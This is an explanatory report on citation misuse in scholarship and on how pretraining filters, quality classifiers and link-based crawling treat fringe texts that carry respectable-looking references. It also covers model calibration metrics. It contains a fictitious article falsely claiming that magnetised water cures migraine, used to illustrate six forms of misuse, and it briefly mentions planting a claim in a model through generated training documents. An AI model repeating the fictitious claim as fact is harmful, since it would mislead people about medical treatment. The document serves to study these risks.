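# Fringe texts with mainstream citations and their effect on the calibration of language models

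## What is citation misuse, and what is a calibrated model?

Citation misuse is the practice of citing works for a claim they do not support. It is an old problem in scholarship, where few readers look up every cited work. It now matters for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) too, because they learn from collections of text too large for anyone to read. Developers rely on software to select the better documents, and a page with a tidy reference list can look like a good one even if the cited works do not support its claims. A model that learns from many such pages may give false answers, and with more confidence than it should. A model's calibration is how closely its confidence matches its share of right answers.

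### Fringe claims and laundered citations

A fringe claim is a claim that the relevant experts reject or that has no adequate evidence. A claim that is fringe today may, in rare cases, prove right. Geologists long dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which later became the basis of plate tectonics. A fringe document can also contain claims that are not fringe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) gives the example of a creationist book that correctly describes the structure of DNA.

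A laundered citation lends a claim credibility that the cited work does not give it. This definition does not depend on the author's motive, so some honest mistakes count as laundering and others don't. A sincere misreading of a trial can lend a claim a good deal of unearned credibility, but a wrong year or a misspelled name lends it none. Someone who sincerely misreads a trial differs from a propagandist mostly in how they respond to correction. In the encyclopedia's example, a palaeontologist who has misidentified a dinosaur bone will listen to colleagues' arguments, whereas a typical creationist avoids such arguments.

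Mistakes of this kind are common. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously. In psychology, *Telephone Games*, a history of one much-used statistic, reports that 9.5% of 3,347 citing claims completely mischaracterised earlier findings. Much of this is presumably carelessness. US federal rules on research misconduct exclude honest error and differences of opinion, and Resnik and Hosseini class citations that misstate a real source as poor scholarship rather than misconduct. A single bad reference is therefore weak evidence of anything worse than a slip. A run of errors that all favour the same claim needs another explanation, though wishful reading often explains it as well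 as deceit does.

A researcher who honestly dissents from the consensus can still report accurately that the trials showed no effect, and then argue that they were too short. The conclusion may be a fringe claim, but the sources support what the researcher cites them for. The unpopularity of a conclusion is therefore little evidence of whether its author cited fairly. Elliott notes in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that dissent can be very harmful when "merchants of doubt" use it against public-health measures, but that it can also promote objectivity and progress.

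### Six forms of misuse in one article

The short article below is fictitious, and so are the works behind it.

> **Magnetised water cures migraine**
>
> Migraine is one of the most common causes of disability (A). In a hospital trial, patients who drank magnetised water had half as many attacks as patients who drank tap water (B). A study of 24 patients also reported relief within a week (C). Magnetised water works by relaxing the blood vessels of the brain (D). A trial in 400 patients has since confirmed the cure (E). The effective dose is one litre a day (F).

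Suppose a librarian looks up all six references and finds the following.

| Reference | What the librarian finds | Form of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A sound survey of how common migraine is, with nothing about water | Real reference that supports only a side fact |
| B | A trial in which both groups had the same number of attacks | Source misreported |
| C | A study of 24 patients with the stated result; three larger trials, absent from the article, showed no effect | Contrary evidence left out |
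| D | A laboratory paper that the journal has retracted because the data were unreliable | Retracted or very weak source |
| E | No such paper | Invented reference |
| F | A review that takes the dose from an older review, which takes it from a handbook that gives no data | Chain of papers that leads back to no data |

Only B and E fail if the librarian compares each sentence with the work cited for it. The survey does show that migraine is common, the 24 patients did report relief, the retracted paper does contain the statement about blood vessels, and the review does recommend a litre a day. But the six references together give the headline claim almost no support. Reference C supports it slightly, and the three missing trials outweigh that support.

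All six forms have counterparts in real scholarship. *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles* (Corneille, Havemann and colleagues, 2023) lists citing irrelevant papers, which makes a point look better supported than it is. Reference A is a mild version, since the sentence it follows is true and the respectable source only appears near the claim. Corneille and colleagues stress that such habits need not be deliberate.

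The best-documented cases of misreporting and omission are in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009). The paper traces every citation among 242 papers on the belief that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. Three papers cited an earlier laboratory paper as confirmation of this belief, although it had reported no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Greenberg calls this citation diversion. Omission had a larger effect. Four papers with supportive data received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, while six papers whose data weakened or refuted the belief received the remaining 6%.

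*Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* reports that researchers in biomedicine and psychology have repeatedly found that favourable citations continue after a journal retracts an article. Invented references are the newest worry, because language models produce them readily. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, and one in 277 did so in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives a much lower rate per reference, with 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000. If the 17% figure for medical quotations is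 roughly right, misreported sources seem far more common than invented ones.

The clearest case of citation chains that lead nowhere involves a mainstream claim. Thousands of documents state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the citations through about 3,700 documents. Between 60% and 80% of the paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the number, and only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the numbers offered original data. Yet both numbers fall within the ranges that Puy and colleagues calculated from existing data, 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water. A chain that ends without data shows that certainty about the claim is unjustified, but it does not show that the claim is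 false.

These counts from journals, books and policy documents show that citation misuse is widespread in the kind of writing that looks most trustworthy. They don't measure how that misuse affects language models.

### How text reaches a model

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, when it first learns to predict text. Developers assemble a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, usually after software has scored and filtered the documents. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Given the article above, the procedure makes "migraine" more probable after "Magnetised water cures", just as it would make the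 next word of a true sentence more probable. The references are also just tokens to predict, and training on them doesn't involve looking up the cited trial. If the trial's report is in the corpus, the model trains on it as a separate document, possibly far from the article that misreports it.

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less text. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, and often on human or automatic ratings of its answers. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage as mainly teaching a general-purpose model to follow instructions, with most factual knowledge already learned in pretraining. But fine-tuning can also add facts. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers do this by training a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

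In retrieval, a search system fetches documents in response to a user's question and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. The magnetised-water article can then influence the answer even if the developers kept it out of the training corpus, but its influence ends with the conversation. An experiment on retrieval is therefore poor evidence about pretraining, where the article is one of many documents and has at most a small but lasting effect.

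### Calibration in ten answers

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition of a calibrated model, which is one whose share of right answers at each level of confidence equals that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a model answers ten short medical questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which three are right, and five at 60% confidence, of which three are also right. Its confidence is about right for the 60% group and much too high for the 90% group. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on this. It sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

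$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten answers this gives 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

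The three right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the two wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. At 60%, right answers contribute 0.16 each and wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. Lower is better on both measures.

Calibration is separate from accuracy, as a comparison with two other imaginary models shows. All three get six answers right.

| Model | Confidence and results | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
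| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | Five answers at 90%, three right; five at 60%, three right | 60% | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Flat | Ten answers at 60%, six right | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Discerning | Five answers at 80%, four right; five at 40%, two right | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |

The flat model has a perfect ECE but is nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score reflects this weakness, so it is worth reporting both. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. A model that is right nine times in ten but always assigns 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.1, compared with zero for the flat model.

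Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If a model answers at 90% confidence that magnetised water cures migraine, that error alone does not make it miscalibrated, since a calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives at that confidence. A more serious problem in practice is that an overall score can hide damage on a narrow set of topics. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test of 1,000 questions, except for ten about laundered claims that it gets wrong at 90% confidence. Those ten add only 0.009 to its expected calibration error (ECE), so anyone looking for such damage has to test those topics separately.

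A model's confidence can be defined in two ways. The first is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities, which researchers often correct for length because longer answers have smaller products. The second is the confidence the model states in words when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". This stated figure is also generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right.

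A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ in how well calibrated they are. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on a multiple-choice test. In African languages, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence also tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small open models. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and it clustered near the top even for wrong answers.

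Token probability is no more reliable a measure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the longer prompt. To test whether the magnetised-water article has raised a model's confidence, an experimenter therefore has to use exactly the same prompt before and after training and state which kind of confidence changed.

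## How do false claims come to carry respectable references?

Mogull's *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017) opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the little reference numbers in medical writing may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". Researchers have compared tens of thousands of references with their sources and found most of them accurate. False claims still end up with long and respectable reference lists, sometimes through carelessness and habit, sometimes deliberately.

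### How often references fail

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of 32,074 quotations and estimated that almost 17% of quotations in medicine are inaccurate. A quotation here is any statement that an author attributes to a source, verbatim or not. Major errors, which make up 8.0% of all quotations, are usually statements that the source does not support at all. For example, some authors made firm statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. A typical minor error is "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

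The rate of quotation errors has not improved since the 1980s, although the published figures seem to show a fall. Jergas and Baethge's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. The update gives a lower rate because it counts differently. Many of the underlying studies reported only the number of references, and papers often use one reference for several statements, so the update estimates the number of statements in those studies, which enlarges the denominator. With this method, the 28 older studies give 17.0%. The method may understate the rate, since the studies that needed no such estimate had an error rate of 21.5%.

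Single studies vary so widely that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) did only slightly better. Medicine isn't unusual. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. Of the cited articles, 7.2% gave no support and another 11.1% were open to other readings.

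At these rates, a medical article with 40 quotations would contain about seven errors, three of them major. If errors were independent, 96% of such articles would contain at least one major error (1 − 0.92⁴⁰). The true share is probably lower, because careless authors make several errors each, but a curator who rejected every document with an unsupported reference would still throw out much of the medical literature. The average is also a poor guide to any particular document, because it describes ordinary authors in medical journals, and someone defending a fringe claim may misuse exactly the few references the claim depends on.

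### From scattered errors to authority

Error rates are calculated from individual statements, and they don't count the sources that an author left out. Greenberg's study of β amyloid in muscle disease shows how selective citation adds up across a field. Supportive papers received nearly all the citations to original data. The 242 papers contained 675 citations about the belief, which formed 220,553 supportive citation paths, or chains of citations from paper to paper. Paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations make 40 two-step paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

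Greenberg calls this growth amplification, the spread of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it. A single review article lay on 63% of all the citation paths, and four reviews from one research group lay on 95%. Small distortions can spread widely in such a network. The three papers that cited a largely negative result as confirmation led to 7,848 supportive paths over the next ten years.

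Some claims presented as fact had no basis in data, which Greenberg calls invention. One example is the idea that β amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage. Twenty-seven papers stated this as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations led to papers with no statement about timing. One paper stated the idea as fact and cited an earlier paper that had only proposed that the deposits "may represent early changes". In another form of invention, seven papers cited abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed articles.

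This can happen without a conspiracy. Greenberg suggests that authors have little more to write about a negative result, and that agreeing with the prevailing view makes it easier to publish and win grants. Many authors may never have come across the critical data, since no review mentioned them. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratory behind the four favourite papers had also published two of the six critical ones. Its members never cited the data in one of these, although they made 104 citations to other original data on β amyloid. Eight of nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained also contained biased or invented support.

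Greenberg studied how a belief spread but did not test experimentally whether it was true. The case may also be extreme. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. The bias was much milder in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature* (2019) found that papers reporting harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none.

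### Citations to retracted work

Papers often keep collecting citations after they are retracted. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (2025) covers 408 retracted documents with 5,693 citations between them, 47.2% of which came at least a year after the retraction. That figure includes any citations made to criticise a paper, so it overstates how many authors were misled.

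Retraction may reduce how often a paper is cited. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* (2024), the median number of citations was 4 before retraction and 1 afterwards, counting from a year after the notice. Papers attract fewer citations as they age, so retraction doesn't account for the whole drop. Articles with the word "retraction" in their titles did not receive significantly fewer of these later citations than the others. Publishers mark most retracted papers. In radiation oncology, 93.5% of 108 retracted studies carried a watermark, according to *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* (2026). But an author who saved the article years ago or took the reference from someone else's list won't see a watermark on the publisher's copy.

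### The Irving footnotes

David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel after she called him a Holocaust denier who twisted evidence. The defence brought in Richard Evans, a professor of modern history at Cambridge. According to the news agency JTA, Evans had previously considered Irving a sound historian, and agreed in court that Irving had discovered many new documents. Irving's books looked like serious archival scholarship, and many reviewers had accepted them as that.

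Evans followed Irving's footnotes back to the documents. As the judge recalled in Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Day 19 Transcript*, Evans had focused on the "chain of documents" that Irving himself relied on to argue that Hitler was relatively friendly towards the Jews. Checking the references a claim depends on is an efficient way to check a suspect author, because if they fail, the claim fails too, however accurate the rest may be. The resulting report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, goes through the evidence case by case, from Hitler's trial in 1924 to the bombing of Dresden in 1945.

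London Socialist Historians' *R. J. Evans, Telling Lies about Hitler* (2020), a review of Evans's book, describes how Irving mistranslated a document that said SS leaders must stay as "the Jews must stay". Irving also presented an order about a single trainload of Jews as a general one. In both cases the document existed and was where the footnote placed it, so a check that confirmed only this would have found nothing wrong. A reader without German could not have spotted the mistranslation.

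Evans has described the task as working out where imaginative reinterpretation ends and deliberate falsification begins. Butterflies and Wheels' *Not one speech can be taken on trust* quotes his conclusions at length. He concludes that reputable historians don't, for instance, suppress the parts of a quotation that go against them or invent reasons to distrust a genuine document because it is inconvenient. To apply these tests, a checker has to read the whole document and know what other evidence exists, not just compare one sentence with one passage.

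Checking Irving's references took an enormous amount of work. Evans's report ran to 740 pages, and History News Network's *Richard Evans* puts his time in the witness box at 24 hours. JPR's *Combating Holocaust Denial Through Law in the United Kingdom* (2000) records a trial of just over two months and a judgment of more than 300 pages, in which the judge rejected every aspect of Irving's case for denial. Evans argued that Irving had counted on readers who lacked the time or expertise to look up his sources. For years this worked. But the review *On the Work of a Hitler Apologist* points out that the footnotes that made the books convincing also made it possible to expose them. If Irving had cited nothing, Evans would have had much less to check. Software can now do part of this work, but only where it can access the cited source.

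### Why references persuade

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested how mentions of science affect belief in false claims. They ran four preregistered online experiments in the United States, with 532, 472, 605 and 382 participants. In the first two, participants read an article falsely claiming that a government laboratory had created the fictional "Valza Virus" and covered it up. In the other two, the article falsely claimed that genetically modified food causes tumours. One version of each article cited scientists and their studies, while the other made the same case through activists. Participants then rated the article from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether it was credible and probably true. The first three experiments also measured participants' trust in science and their ability to judge research methods.

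The table gives the estimated average belief for people one standard deviation above and below the mean in trust.

| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (virus) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2 (virus) | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3 (modified food) | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

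Across the three experiments, scientific content raised belief among high-trust readers by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = 0.50), but had almost no effect among low-trust readers (*g* = 0.06). The effects on willingness to share the article were similar, at 0.48 and 0.02. High-trust readers were much less likely than low-trust readers to believe the activists' version. Citing scientists removed most of the protection their trust had given them, but they still believed the claim no more than low-trust readers did, so trust in science did not make them more gullible overall.

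The results call for some caution because the articles mentioned scientists and studies in the text, which is not quite the same as listing references. Participants also answered the questions about trust after reading the article, so the article may have influenced their answers.

People who were better at judging research methods generally believed the false claims less. But in the third experiment, scientific content raised their belief more than other people's. This happened only with the article that described a real, peer-reviewed animal experiment in detail without mentioning that the journal had retracted it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that published experimental data are what such readers have learned to look for. The result did not appear in the other experiments, so it is only suggestive.

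The fourth experiment tested a way to reduce belief. Before reading, some participants named three examples of people needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust what they are told. Among those who passed an attention check, average belief was 3.23 in this group and 3.54 in a control group that had named interesting landscapes. Naming three benefits of science made no significant difference compared with the control group. The critical exercise lowered belief by a similar amount whether or not the article cited scientists, so it seems to have made people more doubtful in general rather than better at judging scientific support. Because every article was false, the experiment can't show whether the exercise would also lower belief in true ones.

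### A model that learns from the same literature

All of this evidence concerns people and the documents they write. Its implications for language models are inferred, but some follow fairly directly from how training works. A model learns to predict what texts assert. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations outnumbered critical ones by about 30 to 1, while the original evidence consisted of four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, and six critical ones. A model whose confidence followed the number of assertions would be far too sure of the claim, even if it had been trained on all ten papers.

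Giving more weight to highly cited papers would not have helped. Greenberg ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages, and all of the top ten supported the belief. When he simulated a network in which supportive statements also acknowledged the critical evidence, the same method identified five of the six critical papers as authorities. Any rule that treats links or references as a sign of quality would presumably inherit the same bias if a developer used it to choose training text.

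Corrections may also fail to reach the model. A corpus can contain an old copy of a retracted paper and later papers that cite it favourably, and ordinary training does not connect any of them to the retraction notice. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI relying on the written record may propagate the record's quotation errors.

The experiments on readers suggest a further risk. Most references in medical journals are accurate, so a model that learned to put more trust in text with references would often be right. It would then resemble O'Brien's high-trust readers, who were harder to fool until the false claim mentioned scientists. Models can repeat a false claim presented as scholarship, as chatbots did with the invented disease bixonimania, but that alone doesn't show that the references made the difference. Testing this requires giving models the same false claim with and without references.

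## What do training-data quality filters measure?

The magnetised-water article can influence a model's training only if it gets into the corpus, and most web pages do not. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit has collected since 2007, and discard most of it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face made one such selection. Basic filtering of 96 crawls left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates and applying further rules reduced this to the FineWeb corpus of 15 trillion tokens. An educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion.

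Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a long account of the same work, concedes that "high quality" is poorly defined, and in practice calls text low quality if it lowers the performance of a model trained on it. The developers tested each filter by training two small models that differed only in whether the filter had been applied to their data, then comparing the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Although the builders of these filters do not claim to detect truth, it affects the scores indirectly. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, give credit for right answers, so a filter that let in masses of false text about school subjects would probably do badly. But few benchmark questions concern magnetised water, so a model could absorb false claims about it without getting a lower score.

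Many companies keep their selection methods secret, so the published ones may differ from those behind the best-known chatbots.

### Rules on form

The first filters are simple rules. Penedo and colleagues blocked the addresses of adult sites, kept only pages that a language detector scored as English, and removed pages with too much repetition. They also dropped pages that were very short or contained placeholder text or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. To find further rules, they calculated more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of an old crawl and looked for large differences. This led to three new rules, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens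 and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Suppose the magnetised-water article appears as a title, one paragraph and six references on separate lines, with no full stops after the references. One line in eight (12.5%) ends with punctuation, so the article just passes. A seventh reference would lower the share to 11.1%, and the rule would remove the page unless the references ended with full stops. The rule does not check whether the cited works support the text.

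### Classifiers trained on a favoured set

Developers train a quality classifier on examples from a collection they consider good and a sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns which features separate the two groups, and these can include more than punctuation. It then scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep the highest-scoring pages.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 in 2020, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as the favoured texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their version used short word sequences as features and distinguished the favoured texts from ordinary web pages with about 92% accuracy.

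They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085). With samples this large, that *p*-value implies the two cumulative distributions were at most about two percentage points apart, so an article's score gave almost no information about its outlet's reliability. But the fact-checkers rated whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles.

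Subject and style affected the score much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from US high-school newspapers, doubling the length raised the score by 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In essays from an English-language exam, the assigned question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

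Newer classifiers use different favoured sets. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples for the *DataComp-LM* (2024) project's classifier are synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines this classifier with another trained partly on pages that a language model rated as educational.

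A classifier that favours text resembling a chosen set of questions and answers can underrate other kinds of good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one such classifier gave some well-formed, informative texts a 0% probability of being high quality, and suggests that it had learned to treat the format of news articles as a sign of low quality. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a test in which four classifiers ranked a set of web pages mixed with 35 documents of benchmark material. The classifiers that made training more efficient also tended to rank the benchmark material higher, so they may partly measure how closely a text resembles an exam.

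Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a more exact account of what these scores mean. Let *p*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the favoured set and *p*<sub>W</sub>(*x*) its probability in the web crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_F(x)}{p_F(x) + p_W(x)}$$

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A document can therefore score highly because it is rare on the web, even if it isn't especially typical of the favoured set.

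If reference lists are unrelated to the other features, the formula also implies that adding one raises a page's score only when they are more common in the favoured set than among web pages. In an invented example where 30% of favoured documents and 3% of web pages have one, adding a reference list multiplies the odds by ten, which lifts a page's score from 0.5 to 0.91. The effect can therefore differ between a classifier trained on encyclopaedia articles and one trained on Reddit answers. In either case, a laundered citation counts as much as a sound one, unless the wording reveals the difference.

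Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on a set of school science questions. But it often made the models worse at predicting the favoured texts, and with two of the favoured sets they ended up worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter was evidently not collecting text that resembled the favoured set as a whole, and Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly by removing bad text. (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether very large training runs need filters at all.) The magnetised-water article is neither garbled nor full of advertisements, so it isn't the kind of bad text such a filter is good at removing.

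They also found that one classifier had unintentionally learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because the documents it was trained to favour were short. Setting a minimum length for those documents did not remove the bias, which disappeared only after the researchers also matched the lengths of the web examples. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier instead favoured long documents. A classifier could similarly learn by accident to treat references as a sign of high or low quality.

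A further test used a stricter standard of quality, under which a model trained on a cleaner set of documents should learn more efficiently and so predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set. This mostly held when the researchers made text dirty by scrambling the words of some documents, but not when they sorted documents by classifier score. They suggest that such scores come closer to measuring similarity in style or subject than quality. All the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

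### Being cited and citing others

Some filters have relied on links rather than wording. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes. Such a link shows that somebody found the page worth sharing, perhaps because it was outrageous. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in a public replica of this corpus supplied 75% of the documents. British and American news outlets were among the most common sources.

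For LLaMA, released in 2023, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages that did not look like references. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cite reliable sources, so their citations seem a better signal than votes on Reddit. But a page that Wikipedia did not cite could still pass if it resembled the cited ones.

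These citation heuristics reward different things, and a page's author controls some of them much more easily than others.

| Signal | Who controls it | Effect on the magnetised-water article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people link to the page | Mostly other people | None until somebody shares it, and a link from a critic counts as much as one from a believer |
| The page resembles pages that others cite | The author, through wording and layout | Probably helpful, since it reads like a summary of medical research |
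| The page cites respectable works | The author | Helpful if the filter rewards reference lists |

A fringe text can score well on a filter that rewards citing respectable works, because anyone can cite a famous journal. Links from other works are harder to fake, but they don't guarantee accuracy either, as Greenberg's ranking of the muscle-disease papers showed.

Links now affect training data mainly before filtering begins. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reports that the filters in current pretraining pipelines look only at a page's text. The closest things to link data in production are blocklists of certain kinds of site and collections that start from links on social media. None of the filters that Ostendorff reviews counts scholarly citations.

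Common Crawl, however, uses links to decide which sites to visit and how many pages to fetch from each. Its measure, harmonic centrality, adds up the inverse distances from all other sites *y* to a site *x*:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. If 100 sites link directly to a site and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, together they add 100 + 1,000/2 = 600 to its centrality. Only links leading to a site count towards its centrality, so a link from the magnetised-water site to a medical journal can raise the journal's centrality but not the site's own.

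A site's centrality is a weak guide to how classifiers score its pages. Ostendorff simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Visiting the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting sites at random, depending on the classifier. With perfect knowledge of each site's quality, a crawl would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. *DataComp-LM* had already divided a corpus into fifths by PageRank, a link-based measure of centrality. Models trained on each fifth scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 27.8 for a random sample. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) is more positive, and reports that combinations of central and peripheral sites can add useful information to other selection methods.

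None of these studies checked whether central sites are more truthful, since they measured success by classifier scores or benchmarks. Links may be a better guide to reliability than those results suggest. Ostendorff mentions earlier research in which link patterns identified web spam better than page content alone, and a newer project that tries to predict sources' credibility from a graph of 45 million nodes.

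### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

FineWeb-Edu replaces the favoured set with a language model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt describes five points a page can earn, and the model adds them up.

| Point | What earns it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
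| 2 | Some relevance to education, though the page may be superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Suitable for educational use, coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Highly useful up to grade-school level, clearly written, similar to a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning and an easy style |

The prompt contains nothing about truth, accuracy, evidence or sources. Truth can still affect the rating, because a model that classifies a claim as false may rate the page unsuitable for teaching. But that depends on what the model learned in training and how it applies "suitable".

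Penedo and colleagues also chose the school level to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A dense page with 50 references could therefore get a lower rating than a simple page with none. However, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than one trained on FineWeb, so the selection did not disadvantage scholarship in general.

Rating the whole corpus with such a large model would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to imitate it. An embedding model with 110 million parameters turns each page into a list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The developers trained these weights on 410,000 of the ratings and tested them on the other 50,000. They rounded the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 5 and kept pages that scored at least 3,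 the threshold that gave the best balance of benchmark results.

At this threshold the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had scored at least 3 with the share of pages scored at least 3 that the classifier accepted, so the figure measures agreement with Llama. The filter improved benchmark results, as its developers intended. In a test with models of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

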